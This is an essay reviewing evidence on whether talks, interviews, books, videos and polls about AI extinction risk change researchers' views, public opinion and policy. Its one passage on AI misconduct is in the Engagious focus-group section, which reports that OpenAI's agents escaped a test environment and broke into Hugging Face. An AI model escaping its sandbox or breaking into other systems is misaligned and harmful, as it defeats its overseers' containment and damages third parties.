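Many people think a halt is too much to ask. One reader of MIRI's strategy thought it premature to shut down a whole field based on largely informal arguments. Da Rui and Fournes argue that the claim that a pause is impossible is partly self-fulfilling, because people who believe it don't try. They add that a movement needs one clear demand, and that voters who care about catastrophic risk would help pass any serious safety law. The last point is the strongest, since it doesn't depend on getting a pause.

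Legislators can now at least propose a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a new government department had staff and safety rules, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Both versions of the bill are still in committee. President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

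The bill also shows how much people still have to settle once they accept that superintelligence is dangerous. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. A plain warning can convince a legislator that some AI should be banned, but people with technical knowledge still have to help define which AI the ban covers.

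### Longer timelines and more hopeful research

MIRI's conclusion depends on short timelines and pessimism about research, and many people reject one or both. The reader who called a halt premature put the chance of human extinction from AI below 20%, and believed several people at MIRI put it above 80% this century without a global pause. The same reader complained that MIRI made no new predictions that anyone could check before the disaster. Someone replied that we can forecast the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather in two months. Another reader answered that climate forecasts for 2100 come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070. The lack of checkable predictions is a fair objection to MIRI's confidence, but it does not show that the risk is small.

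If superhuman AI is 30 years away, alignment researchers have time to make progress, a student persuaded today can become a professor, and there is little reason to halt AI development now. An off-switch, meaning the ability to halt it later, is still worth having, because international agreements can take years to negotiate and preparing to halt is much less disruptive than halting. Legislators would also still need someone to explain the basic facts.

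The argument from the ratio of researchers to advocates is weaker, because research stays useful over time. If the number of advocates grows tenfold by 2040, about 560 advocates will be able to use the work of today's 202.5 researchers, or 0.36 researchers per advocate. By the same formula, adding a researcher would then be better whenever *b* is above 0.36. The advice to shift people into advocacy now therefore depends more on short timelines than it first appears to.

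Suppose instead that AI is advancing quickly but alignment research is going well. Someone must still ensure that every developer uses the results, including those who would rather save the time and money, and governments are the obvious candidates. A conditional ban like the one in the Pro-Human AI Declaration suits this case. It ends once scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public supports building it, so an optimist can sign the declaration and expect the ban to be short.

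People can be candid whatever their forecast, but the forecast changes what they can honestly say. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 20% cannot honestly tell a legislator that superhuman AI will kill everyone. A reader of *Communications in Hard Mode* suggested saying that alignment might be very difficult, and that developers should therefore make a very sound case for safety before they build agents smarter than people. A MIRI employee replied, in a personal capacity, that MIRI speaks for itself and does not claim to represent all experts. The reader's message is also plain, and most legislators would find a one-in-five chance of extinction alarming. But that message leads more naturally to a law requiring proof of safety than to an immediate worldwide halt.

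## Do conversations and readings change AI researchers' minds?

The case for outreach to AI researchers depends on whether it can change their minds. A few people have tried to find out by talking to researchers or giving them something to read, then asking what they thought. These studies are small and rely mostly on the researchers' self-reports. AI also improved very quickly during the years of the studies, and that alone may have changed many minds.

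### Interviews before ChatGPT

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from among researchers who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences and found the other five through recommendations. In each interview, Gates asked when very general AI might arrive and then presented two arguments for worrying about it, the alignment problem and instrumental convergence.

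About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. They disagreed among themselves about both arguments. Some who rejected the first argument expected developers to solve the problem as part of their normal work or catch it in testing. Many assumed that companies, governments or somebody else were already handling it.

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees two yes-or-no questions, and 82 replied. About 42 of them (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new at work. Even if it had no effect on anyone who didn't answer, the interview had a lasting effect on the beliefs of about 43% of all 97, which is a lot for one conversation of under an hour.

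But the question did not ask which way their beliefs had changed. Someone who came away thinking the case for AI risk was weaker could truthfully say yes. The researchers were also replying to the person who had interviewed them, and yes was the polite answer. A comparison group would have helped, such as researchers whom Gates had interviewed for an hour about another topic.

Near the end of some interviews, Gates asked researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 of 58 said yes. The share among all interviewees was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the people Gates didn't ask had changed their minds, it would be 25%. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later. Neither researchers' forecasts about AI nor their first reactions to the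 arguments predicted a lasting effect. Advocates therefore can't easily tell in advance who is worth talking to, but they can learn something by asking at the end whether the person has changed their mind.

Fewer people were willing to change their research. Of the 55 researchers whose interest in alignment work Gates recorded, 13 were potentially interested, and again Gates was less likely to ask the skeptics. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to know more, or need a specific research question or some incentive. None of the people who later did something new at work had expressed this interest in the interview. Perhaps the changes were minor, or perhaps people are bad at predicting what they will do after an unfamiliar conversation.

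Researchers rarely worried about very general AI unless they expected it to arrive at some point. About a fifth thought it never would, usually because they could not see how current methods would lead there. Of the 30 who said "never" at any point, nine went on to give a date, though four of those dates were more than 200 years away. Gates could explain why a very capable system might be dangerous, but had no such system to show them in 2022.

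### Readings that researchers like

In a later pilot study, Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 randomly chosen authors from three machine learning conferences to read or watch eight short introductions to AI safety. Participants rated how much they liked and agreed with each one, and how informative it was.

Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* did best on all three. The researchers generally preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. They liked two pieces that dwell on catastrophe least, one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and one by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Several complained about philosophical approaches and appeals to fear, and asked for empirical evidence. This matches the advice Steinhardt and Hobbhahn had given from experience.

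Surprisingly, the winning text argues in part that machine learning researchers underrate philosophy. They seem willing to tolerate a philosophical point from a colleague who starts with machine learning. But the study cannot separate the effects of author, style and message, because the pieces differed in all three. Every participant also read all eight pieces in the same order, so an early piece may have affected reactions to later ones. One of the better-liked pieces was a talk by Gates, who was running the study.

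A more serious limitation is that Gates and Burns did not measure changes of opinion, and people can enjoy a text without changing their minds. One reader of their results pointed out that the gentlest introductions might be the most persuasive but might lead people into work with little bearing on extinction. An unwelcome argument might also bother a reader for months and eventually change their mind, which ratings collected soon after reading can't show.

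### Field's survey

Field did measure opinions before and after reading. He surveyed 111 AI experts on how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which he had distilled from the objections in 42 of Gates's interviews with the help of a language model. He then randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings and asked about the statements again. The readings were an excerpt in which Stuart Russell explains the alignment problem; Bill Joy's warning about future technologies, which is mostly not about AI; a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; and, as the control, an ordinary magazine article about AI misuse.

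Before reading anything, 77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is an easy statement to agree with. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. And 42% thought AI able to outdo the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about.

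Participants liked Russell's excerpt best. Concern rose slightly overall after the readings, but none of the readings had a statistically significant effect. Some objections were about method. One participant disliked arguments that extrapolate trends, remarking that the same reasoning applied to computer chips would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows.

The readings took less than five minutes. Field's sample was also too small to show much, since only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations. On the statement that people overstate the risks, that is one point on a five-point scale, the difference between "neutral" and "disagree". Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading is more sensitive,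 but Field could still have missed a worthwhile change.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it, and Muehlhauser believed the same in 2014. Only 21% of Field's participants knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and those who knew less about it were more likely to think that people overstate the risks. Among participants who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

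The correlation doesn't show that teaching researchers these concepts would make them more concerned. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it, so the concern may have come first. Something else might also cause both. For example, expecting powerful AI soon might make people more worried and more curious.

The make-up of the sample could by itself produce much of the pattern. About one participant in eleven was an AI safety researcher, and most of these came from the fellowship that funded Field's study. They know the vocabulary because they need it for their work, and on average they disagreed much more strongly than everyone else with the claim that people overstate the risks (1.6 on the five-point scale, against about 3.3). If they also scored two points higher than the others on Field's 0-to-4 scale of familiarity with instrumental convergence, the whole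 sample would show a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity had no connection with concern within either group. This assumes a plausible spread of familiarity scores, and the result is close to the −0.23 that Field found.

A much larger survey also casts doubt on the idea that researchers unfamiliar with AI risk are unconcerned. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 5%, both overall and among those who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who can't remember ever thinking about a question may make up a number on the spot, so this is not strong evidence about considered beliefs. But it suggests that many researchers who have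 never heard the argument properly don't dismiss its conclusion.

To test whether teaching works, someone could offer a short course to a few hundred researchers, randomly choose who takes it now and who waits a year, and compare the two groups before the second group starts. In Field's study, only the readings were assigned at random, and they were probably too short to teach anyone much.

### Arkose

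Gates later turned the interviews into a service. Arkose, a nonprofit Gates founded, offered video or phone calls to professors, research engineers and other experienced machine learning professionals. The calls covered catastrophic risks from AI, the safety research closest to each participant's expertise, and available funding and jobs. This met the need Gates's interviewees had expressed for something specific to work on. Arkose could also introduce participants to any of 41 AI safety advisers, and it checked on the progress of participants who set themselves goals.

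Arkose held calls with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025. The calls averaged 37 minutes, and 96% of the people had only one. Arkose found 179 of the 311 by emailing authors of papers at the main machine learning conferences whom it judged most likely to benefit. It sent 200 to 500 emails a week, and 2.3% of recipients responded, or about 5 to 12 people a week. At that rate, at least twice as many as 179 people would have responded over a year and a half, so either many who responded never had a call or Arkose didn't always send that many emails.

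Arkose sent participants a feedback form after their first call, and 52% answered. Of those, 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. If it had no such effect on people who didn't answer, it accelerated the involvement of about 41% of all participants, or some 126 people. The true figure might be higher, since busy people don't always fill in forms, even when they found a call useful.

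Participants who said "accelerated" usually meant a modest gain. Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved* reports that, of the first 86 people who answered, 61.6% expected to become involved up to three months sooner, 13.9% expected to gain between three months and a year, and 3.5% (three people) reported a significant change of direction. If later callers were similar, and if we again assume no effect on those who didn't answer, about 9% of all participants gained more than three months. These were also predictions, which participants made just after a friendly conversation with someone who hoped to hear that it had helped.

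Arkose argued that bringing a professor into AI safety one to three months earlier is a great outcome. Whether it is depends on what the professor does afterwards. The extra months could be valuable if the professor goes on to supervise several students in the field, but they are not worth much if the professor only reads a few papers. Arkose followed up with participants after six months and reported that they had taken a variety of concrete steps. When a reader asked about career changes and published research, Arkose replied that privacy made it hard to share individual successes.

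By 2025 Arkose was running out of money. In its last appeal, it asked for $200,000, which with its remaining funds would have paid for another year and 300 to 800 more calls. The new money alone comes to $250 to $667 a call, so the full cost would have been higher. The projected number of calls also looks optimistic, because Arkose had been holding about 200 a year. At that rate, each call would have cost at least $1,000.

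Based on its own projection and counting only the new money, Arkose would have spent at least $620 to $1,640 for each person who reported any acceleration, and $2,800 to $7,400 for each who gained more than three months. These sums are small compared with the cost of paying a researcher. The 37 projects that followed the Puerto Rico conference received an average of about $190,000 each, nearly as much as Arkose wanted for a year. But a grant pays for research, while a call may only speed up a decision that someone would have made anyway.

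Arkose applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and some minor ones. Several said it was close to meeting their standard, but Arkose got little or no explanation for the rejections and closed. When asked why it was turned down, it guessed that funders might fear a clumsy approach would put senior researchers off AI safety. Outsiders can't tell whether the funders doubted the results or had better uses for the money, so the closure is weak evidence about whether the calls worked.

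The calls also reached only people who agreed to one. Almost 98% of the people Arkose emailed did not respond, and they were probably less interested in AI risk than those who accepted. Arkose's results are therefore evidence that a call can help a curious researcher get started, but almost no evidence about whether it can persuade a skeptical one.

### Did AI itself do the persuading?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most famous researchers to change their minds about AI risk, have mostly attributed the change to advances in AI. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer thought so. Recent language models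 had impressed him. He also came to think that digital systems might learn better than brains, because thousands of copies of one model can share whatever each of them learns.

Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that July that he and other leading scientists had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. He has said he knew about the arguments for AI risk before ChatGPT, from reading and from his students, but had not taken them seriously enough. In an essay that August, he wrote that accepting these arguments means questioning the value of one's own work, which gives researchers a motive to ignore them.

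People can be wrong about why they changed their minds, and two eminent researchers may not be typical. Still, Bengio's account fits what Gates found. The argument had been available to him for years, and it seemed urgent only after visible progress in AI. But LeCun watched the same systems improve and, according to Field, put the probability of catastrophe below 1% at the end of 2023. A researcher can be impressed by a language model and still think that people will always be able to control it.

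The AI Impacts surveys track the views of researchers more generally. Each asked when there would be an even chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, which researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives the forecast dates from all four surveys.

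| Survey | Researchers who answered | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The forecast barely moved in the first six years, then came forward by 12 years in a single year. (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the change at 13 years, from 2060.) ChatGPT came out between the two surveys that show this change. Conversations like Gates's cannot have directly caused a change this large. Gates and Arkose together spoke to about 400 people, whereas AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 for the 2023 survey. Even if all 400 had been in that group and had completely changed their minds, they would have made up only 2% of it.

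This doesn't prove that better AI was the cause. The first half of 2023 also brought Hinton's resignation, the one-sentence statement on extinction and a lot of news coverage, so researchers were hearing more arguments just as they were seeing better systems. The surveys also don't follow the same people, so some of the change may come from new researchers with different views. AI Impacts contacts researchers who have published recently, and in 2023 it expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, though it says this made little difference to the answers about extinction. The dates also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, researchers who estimated when machines could take over every occupation gave a median of 2098, 56 years later than the median for when machines could do every task.

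Researchers' estimates of the danger changed less than their forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. The median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction in both 2016 and 2023, even though the expected date of human-level AI had moved 14 years closer. By the end of 2024, the median for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 10%, twice what it had been a year earlier. The doubling exaggerates the change, because most people answer such questions in round numbers, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of researchers answered 10% or more in 2023, depending on the wording. In 2024, 51% did across all the wordings. The mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. The earlier figure is quoted in *Views on AI Existential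 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard talk.

Progress seems to have mainly convinced researchers that powerful AI was coming sooner. Their estimates of how dangerous it would be rose only a little, which leaves room for conversations to change their minds. A researcher who thought human-level AI was impossible in 2022 had little reason to listen to an argument about its goals. By 2024, many such people had dropped that objection but had still never considered the argument about goals. If this is right, conversations may achieve more now than when Gates began. They may also have delayed effects that a survey after six months would miss, as with Bengio, who remembered the arguments when the evidence changed.

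### How worried researchers are now

Critics doubt that the AI Impacts numbers mean much. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without explaining how it would happen. Others object that building AI doesn't give researchers special knowledge of its long-term effects. Grace answers that people often reassure the public by saying that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false whether or not the estimates are any good.

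Another complaint is that worried researchers are more likely to respond. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying participants and mentioning only the future of AI progress in the invitation. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The response rate fell from 15% that year to 10% in 2024. The 2024 sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. In interviews by Field and colleagues, company researchers took an explosive acceleration of AI more seriously than academics did, so a sample with more company researchers might have been more worried.

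Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey of more than 4,000 researchers. Asked to say in their own words what worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, behind malicious use (11%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). This is still compatible with the 10% figure, because a person can put a 10% chance on a catastrophe decades away and worry more about fraud this year. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, too, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Advocates who cite the 10% figure should not suggest that half the field is deeply worried about extinction.

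Newer surveys are harder to compare. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe within five years, but a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a similarly low threshold in its survey of May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions but are mostly not AI specialists, gave 70%.

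In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. But almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of practitioners in a different sample were favourable about AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of the experts the Pew Research Center surveyed in 2025. Pew chose its experts differently, so the gap may not reflect a change in opinion.

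Researchers who have become more worried do not agree on what should happen. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, but when asked what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The share who wanted much slower development had risen from 5% to 9%. In the Cybernews survey nearly two years later, almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, and *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping them. Because the samples differ so much, these results are only weak evidence of a trend. Researchers also seem much more willing to support more safety research than a slowdown, so an advocate who wants a halt would still have to persuade many of those who accept that AI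 is dangerous.

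## Do talks, books and campaigns change public opinion and policy?

People who campaign about AI risk try to influence four things that are easy to confuse. Attention is whether people watch, read or hear about the risk. Belief is how likely or serious they think it is. Priority is how much they care about it compared with other issues, such as the cost of living. Political action includes writing to a legislator, voting on the issue and passing a law. A film can attract millions of viewers without changing how people vote, and most of the available evidence is about attention and belief.

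*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that when voters rank an issue low, officials and interest groups mostly settle it among themselves. A public that agrees with the campaigners but votes on other issues may therefore have little effect on policy.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. About 180 people came. Before and after the event, the two men asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results for the 89 people whose before and after answers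 they could match. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard or read only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them. All the groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' larger shift was not just a result of having more room to move. Perhaps the experts already knew Soares's arguments, and only some of Kestin's objections were new to them. If so, newcomers might also lower their estimates a little as they learned more, but two people are too few to tell.

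This is evidence about belief, and it has several weaknesses. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and before it began they put the risk at about ten times the median that AI researchers gave in 2023. There was no comparison group, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, so he had an interest in the result. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 respondents was about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

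Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. People can agree with this without ranking AI above any other issue, so the answers are weak evidence of the kind of priority that matters to a politician. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a clip of the talk also went viral on TikTok, but the people who watched it there did not fill in a survey.

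### Experiments with messages

People who have not chosen to hear about AI risk seem harder to persuade. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal experiment on the American public. Before and after reading one short argument, participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3%.

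As a decoy, AI Impacts included the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production, presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates. Some of the reaction to the real arguments was therefore probably noise or politeness. In an early round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them (21 against 7). The Harvard audience also heard objections, but they heard Soares answer them.

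Noah Wilson, who had taken a course on AI safety, got a much more encouraging result from a similar exercise. He gave each of 100 people one of four short texts and asked how it had affected them. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, with no statistically significant difference between the texts. But Wilson did not measure concern beforehand, had no control group, and recruited 20 of the participants from his friends and family. His texts differed from those AI Impacts used, but the way he asked about concern probably explains much of the gap between 79% and 20%. People who have just read a warning can easily say it worried them, even if their estimate of the risk has not changed.

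In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method produces a clear ranking, but it only compares the six messages with each other, so it does not show that warnings about extinction fail or that the winning message works. The researchers, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, also did not observe whether anyone signed a petition or called a legislator. Their own focus groups give a reason to doubt the winning theme, because people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

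Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction is a poor subject because reminders of death make people defensive, and because people engage most with things that resemble their own experience. The 1983 film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and did affect public opinion, is an obvious counterexample. They reply that millions of people in 1983 remembered the Second World War, and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If that is right, warnings about AI should work better once people have a real event to picture.

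*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the political message-testing firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups in which participants reacted to a script as they listened. In late July 2026, the script justified worry about catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed like conjecture to them.

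These were small groups, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. But AI Impacts had also found that an appeal to expert opinion was the least effective of its arguments. A reader suggested that this argument may have pulled participants' estimates down, because it mentioned experts who put the risk at 5%, while participants had started at an average of 24%.

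Participants in the first round of focus groups also supported all six policies in the script, such as a "kill switch" and compulsory reports of worrying incidents, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Campaigners who only want a testing law may therefore not need to convince the public that everyone could die, though those who want a worldwide halt probably have more to explain.

### Many believers, few voters

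Polls show that concern about extinction has grown, mostly among liberals. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 Americans who answered YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov (2025) reported an increase over that year. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and 2026 concern rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by one point among conservatives. The question is a little ambiguous, since a person can be very concerned about something they think is unlikely.

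Concern about everyday harm has grown too. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). People mentioned jobs, schools and the electricity that data centres use, which they can worry about without having an opinion about superintelligence.

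Very few voters consider AI a top issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely without ranking AI as important.

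In these figures, only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of the 73% who did not (4% of all voters). Rounding makes both percentages rough, but voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue. If so, convincing more people of the danger would not by itself produce many more people who vote on it.

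Many of those voters may not expect extinction and may just give a gloomy answer when a pollster asks. Or they may expect it but see nothing a politician could do about it. The Argument's data director, Lakshya Jain, thinks the danger remains theoretical until people see an effect on their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares it with abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

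Gallup's *Most Important Problem* is a harder test of concern about AI, because people can name any problem they like. In August, September and October 2026, 1% named the advancement of computers and technology. This may understate the concern, since someone who fears losing their job to a chatbot might answer "unemployment".

| Question | What it measures | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race, liberals (YouGov) | Belief | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
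| The same, conservatives | Belief | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | Belief | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Technology is the country's most important problem (Gallup) | Priority | 1% (August 2026) | 1% (October 2026) |

Questions about policy get much higher percentages, but the answers depend on the choices people are given. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Only 21% preferred a ban on more powerful AI to binding oversight, but 63% preferred a ban to no regulation at all.

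### What an hour of attention costs

Attention is the only outcome whose cost is known. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, began making videos about AI in 2025. Its first long video, about the *AI 2027* scenario, got 8.9 million views, when the charity had hoped for 15,000 to 50,000. Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, puts the cost at about $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour of viewing. The second video, about Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler, cost slightly more and got 2.7 million views, at 39 cents per hour of viewing.

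Each of Arkose's calls to a researcher costs at least $1,000. The same amount spent on the first video bought about 9,000 hours of viewing. Messinger guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the charity's website. On that guess, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33 for the first video, and between $1.17 and $117 for the second. Messinger says the team has no good data on who watches or whether they do anything differently afterwards.

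Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to allow for such differences when they compared YouTube channels. They start with the minutes people spend watching, then multiply by three weights:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The audience weight is 1 for an average person and higher for someone with more influence. Fidelity is how well the video conveys its message compared with the videos of Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety. Alignment, which runs from −1 to 1, is how closely the message matches the one the evaluator wants people to hear. Good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Promoting a video through YouTube's advertising or a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and paying people the world's average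 wage to watch would buy 10.

Much of the channels' advantage comes from the weights. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that Miles's videos had cost about $1 million and been watched for 31.6 million minutes, or 32 minutes per dollar. An audience weight of 12 raises this to as many as 380. They chose a high weight because all of the roughly 50 people they asked named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. But this evidence has the same weakness as MIRI's evidence for the Harry Potter novel.

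A maker of short videos disputed even the unweighted numbers, saying he should score 389 instead of 18 because the estimate had missed most of his audience's viewing and overstated his costs threefold. Abramovitch and Chen had counted the weeks he worked unpaid as a cost, which seems fair, since he could have spent them on something else. He also said that viewers watched about 12% of his most popular podcasts, not the 33% that the pair had assumed for most channels. So people can disagree by a factor of 20 about the cost of attention, even without considering whether that attention changes beliefs.

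These are also average rather than marginal costs. Views fell from 8.9 million to 2.7 million, so a second success may not be as cheap as the first. Messinger suspects that *AI 2027* was an unusually good subject, since a BBC video about it also did far better than usual.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

MIRI's book got a lot of attention. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares have had millions of views, according to MIRI (2025). Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, praised it, as did Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Some reviewers called it a must-read, while others dismissed it. MIRI spent far more producing and promoting the book than it earned from it, but had never expected a profit.

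There is less evidence that the book changed beliefs. MIRI's staff found that strangers and friends took the danger more seriously than before, and some members of Congress told them that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. The members may have been being polite, though they did not have to mention it. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact. The Argument's poll, taken about eight months after publication, shows that the book had not made AI a leading issue for many voters.

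Donations are a more demanding test of the book's effect than praise. In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors, plus $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The total of $3.4 million was 57% of the target but still the most MIRI had ever raised in this way. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) adds that 195 of the donors were new and gave 38% of the $1.8 million, or about $685,000. If the book brought them in, they were a tiny share of its millions of viewers. Many readers may have acted in other ways, or agreed with the book without seeing a reason to fund MIRI.

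Two donors made up the shortfall early in 2026. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Together they gave almost four times what the fundraiser had raised. MIRI does not say whether the book had persuaded either of them. If it had, its most valuable effect was the money it helped raise from two readers, although it was written for the general public.

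### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving the company. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk rose sharply over the following weeks, but the timing alone does not show that one insider had done what years of books and talks had not.

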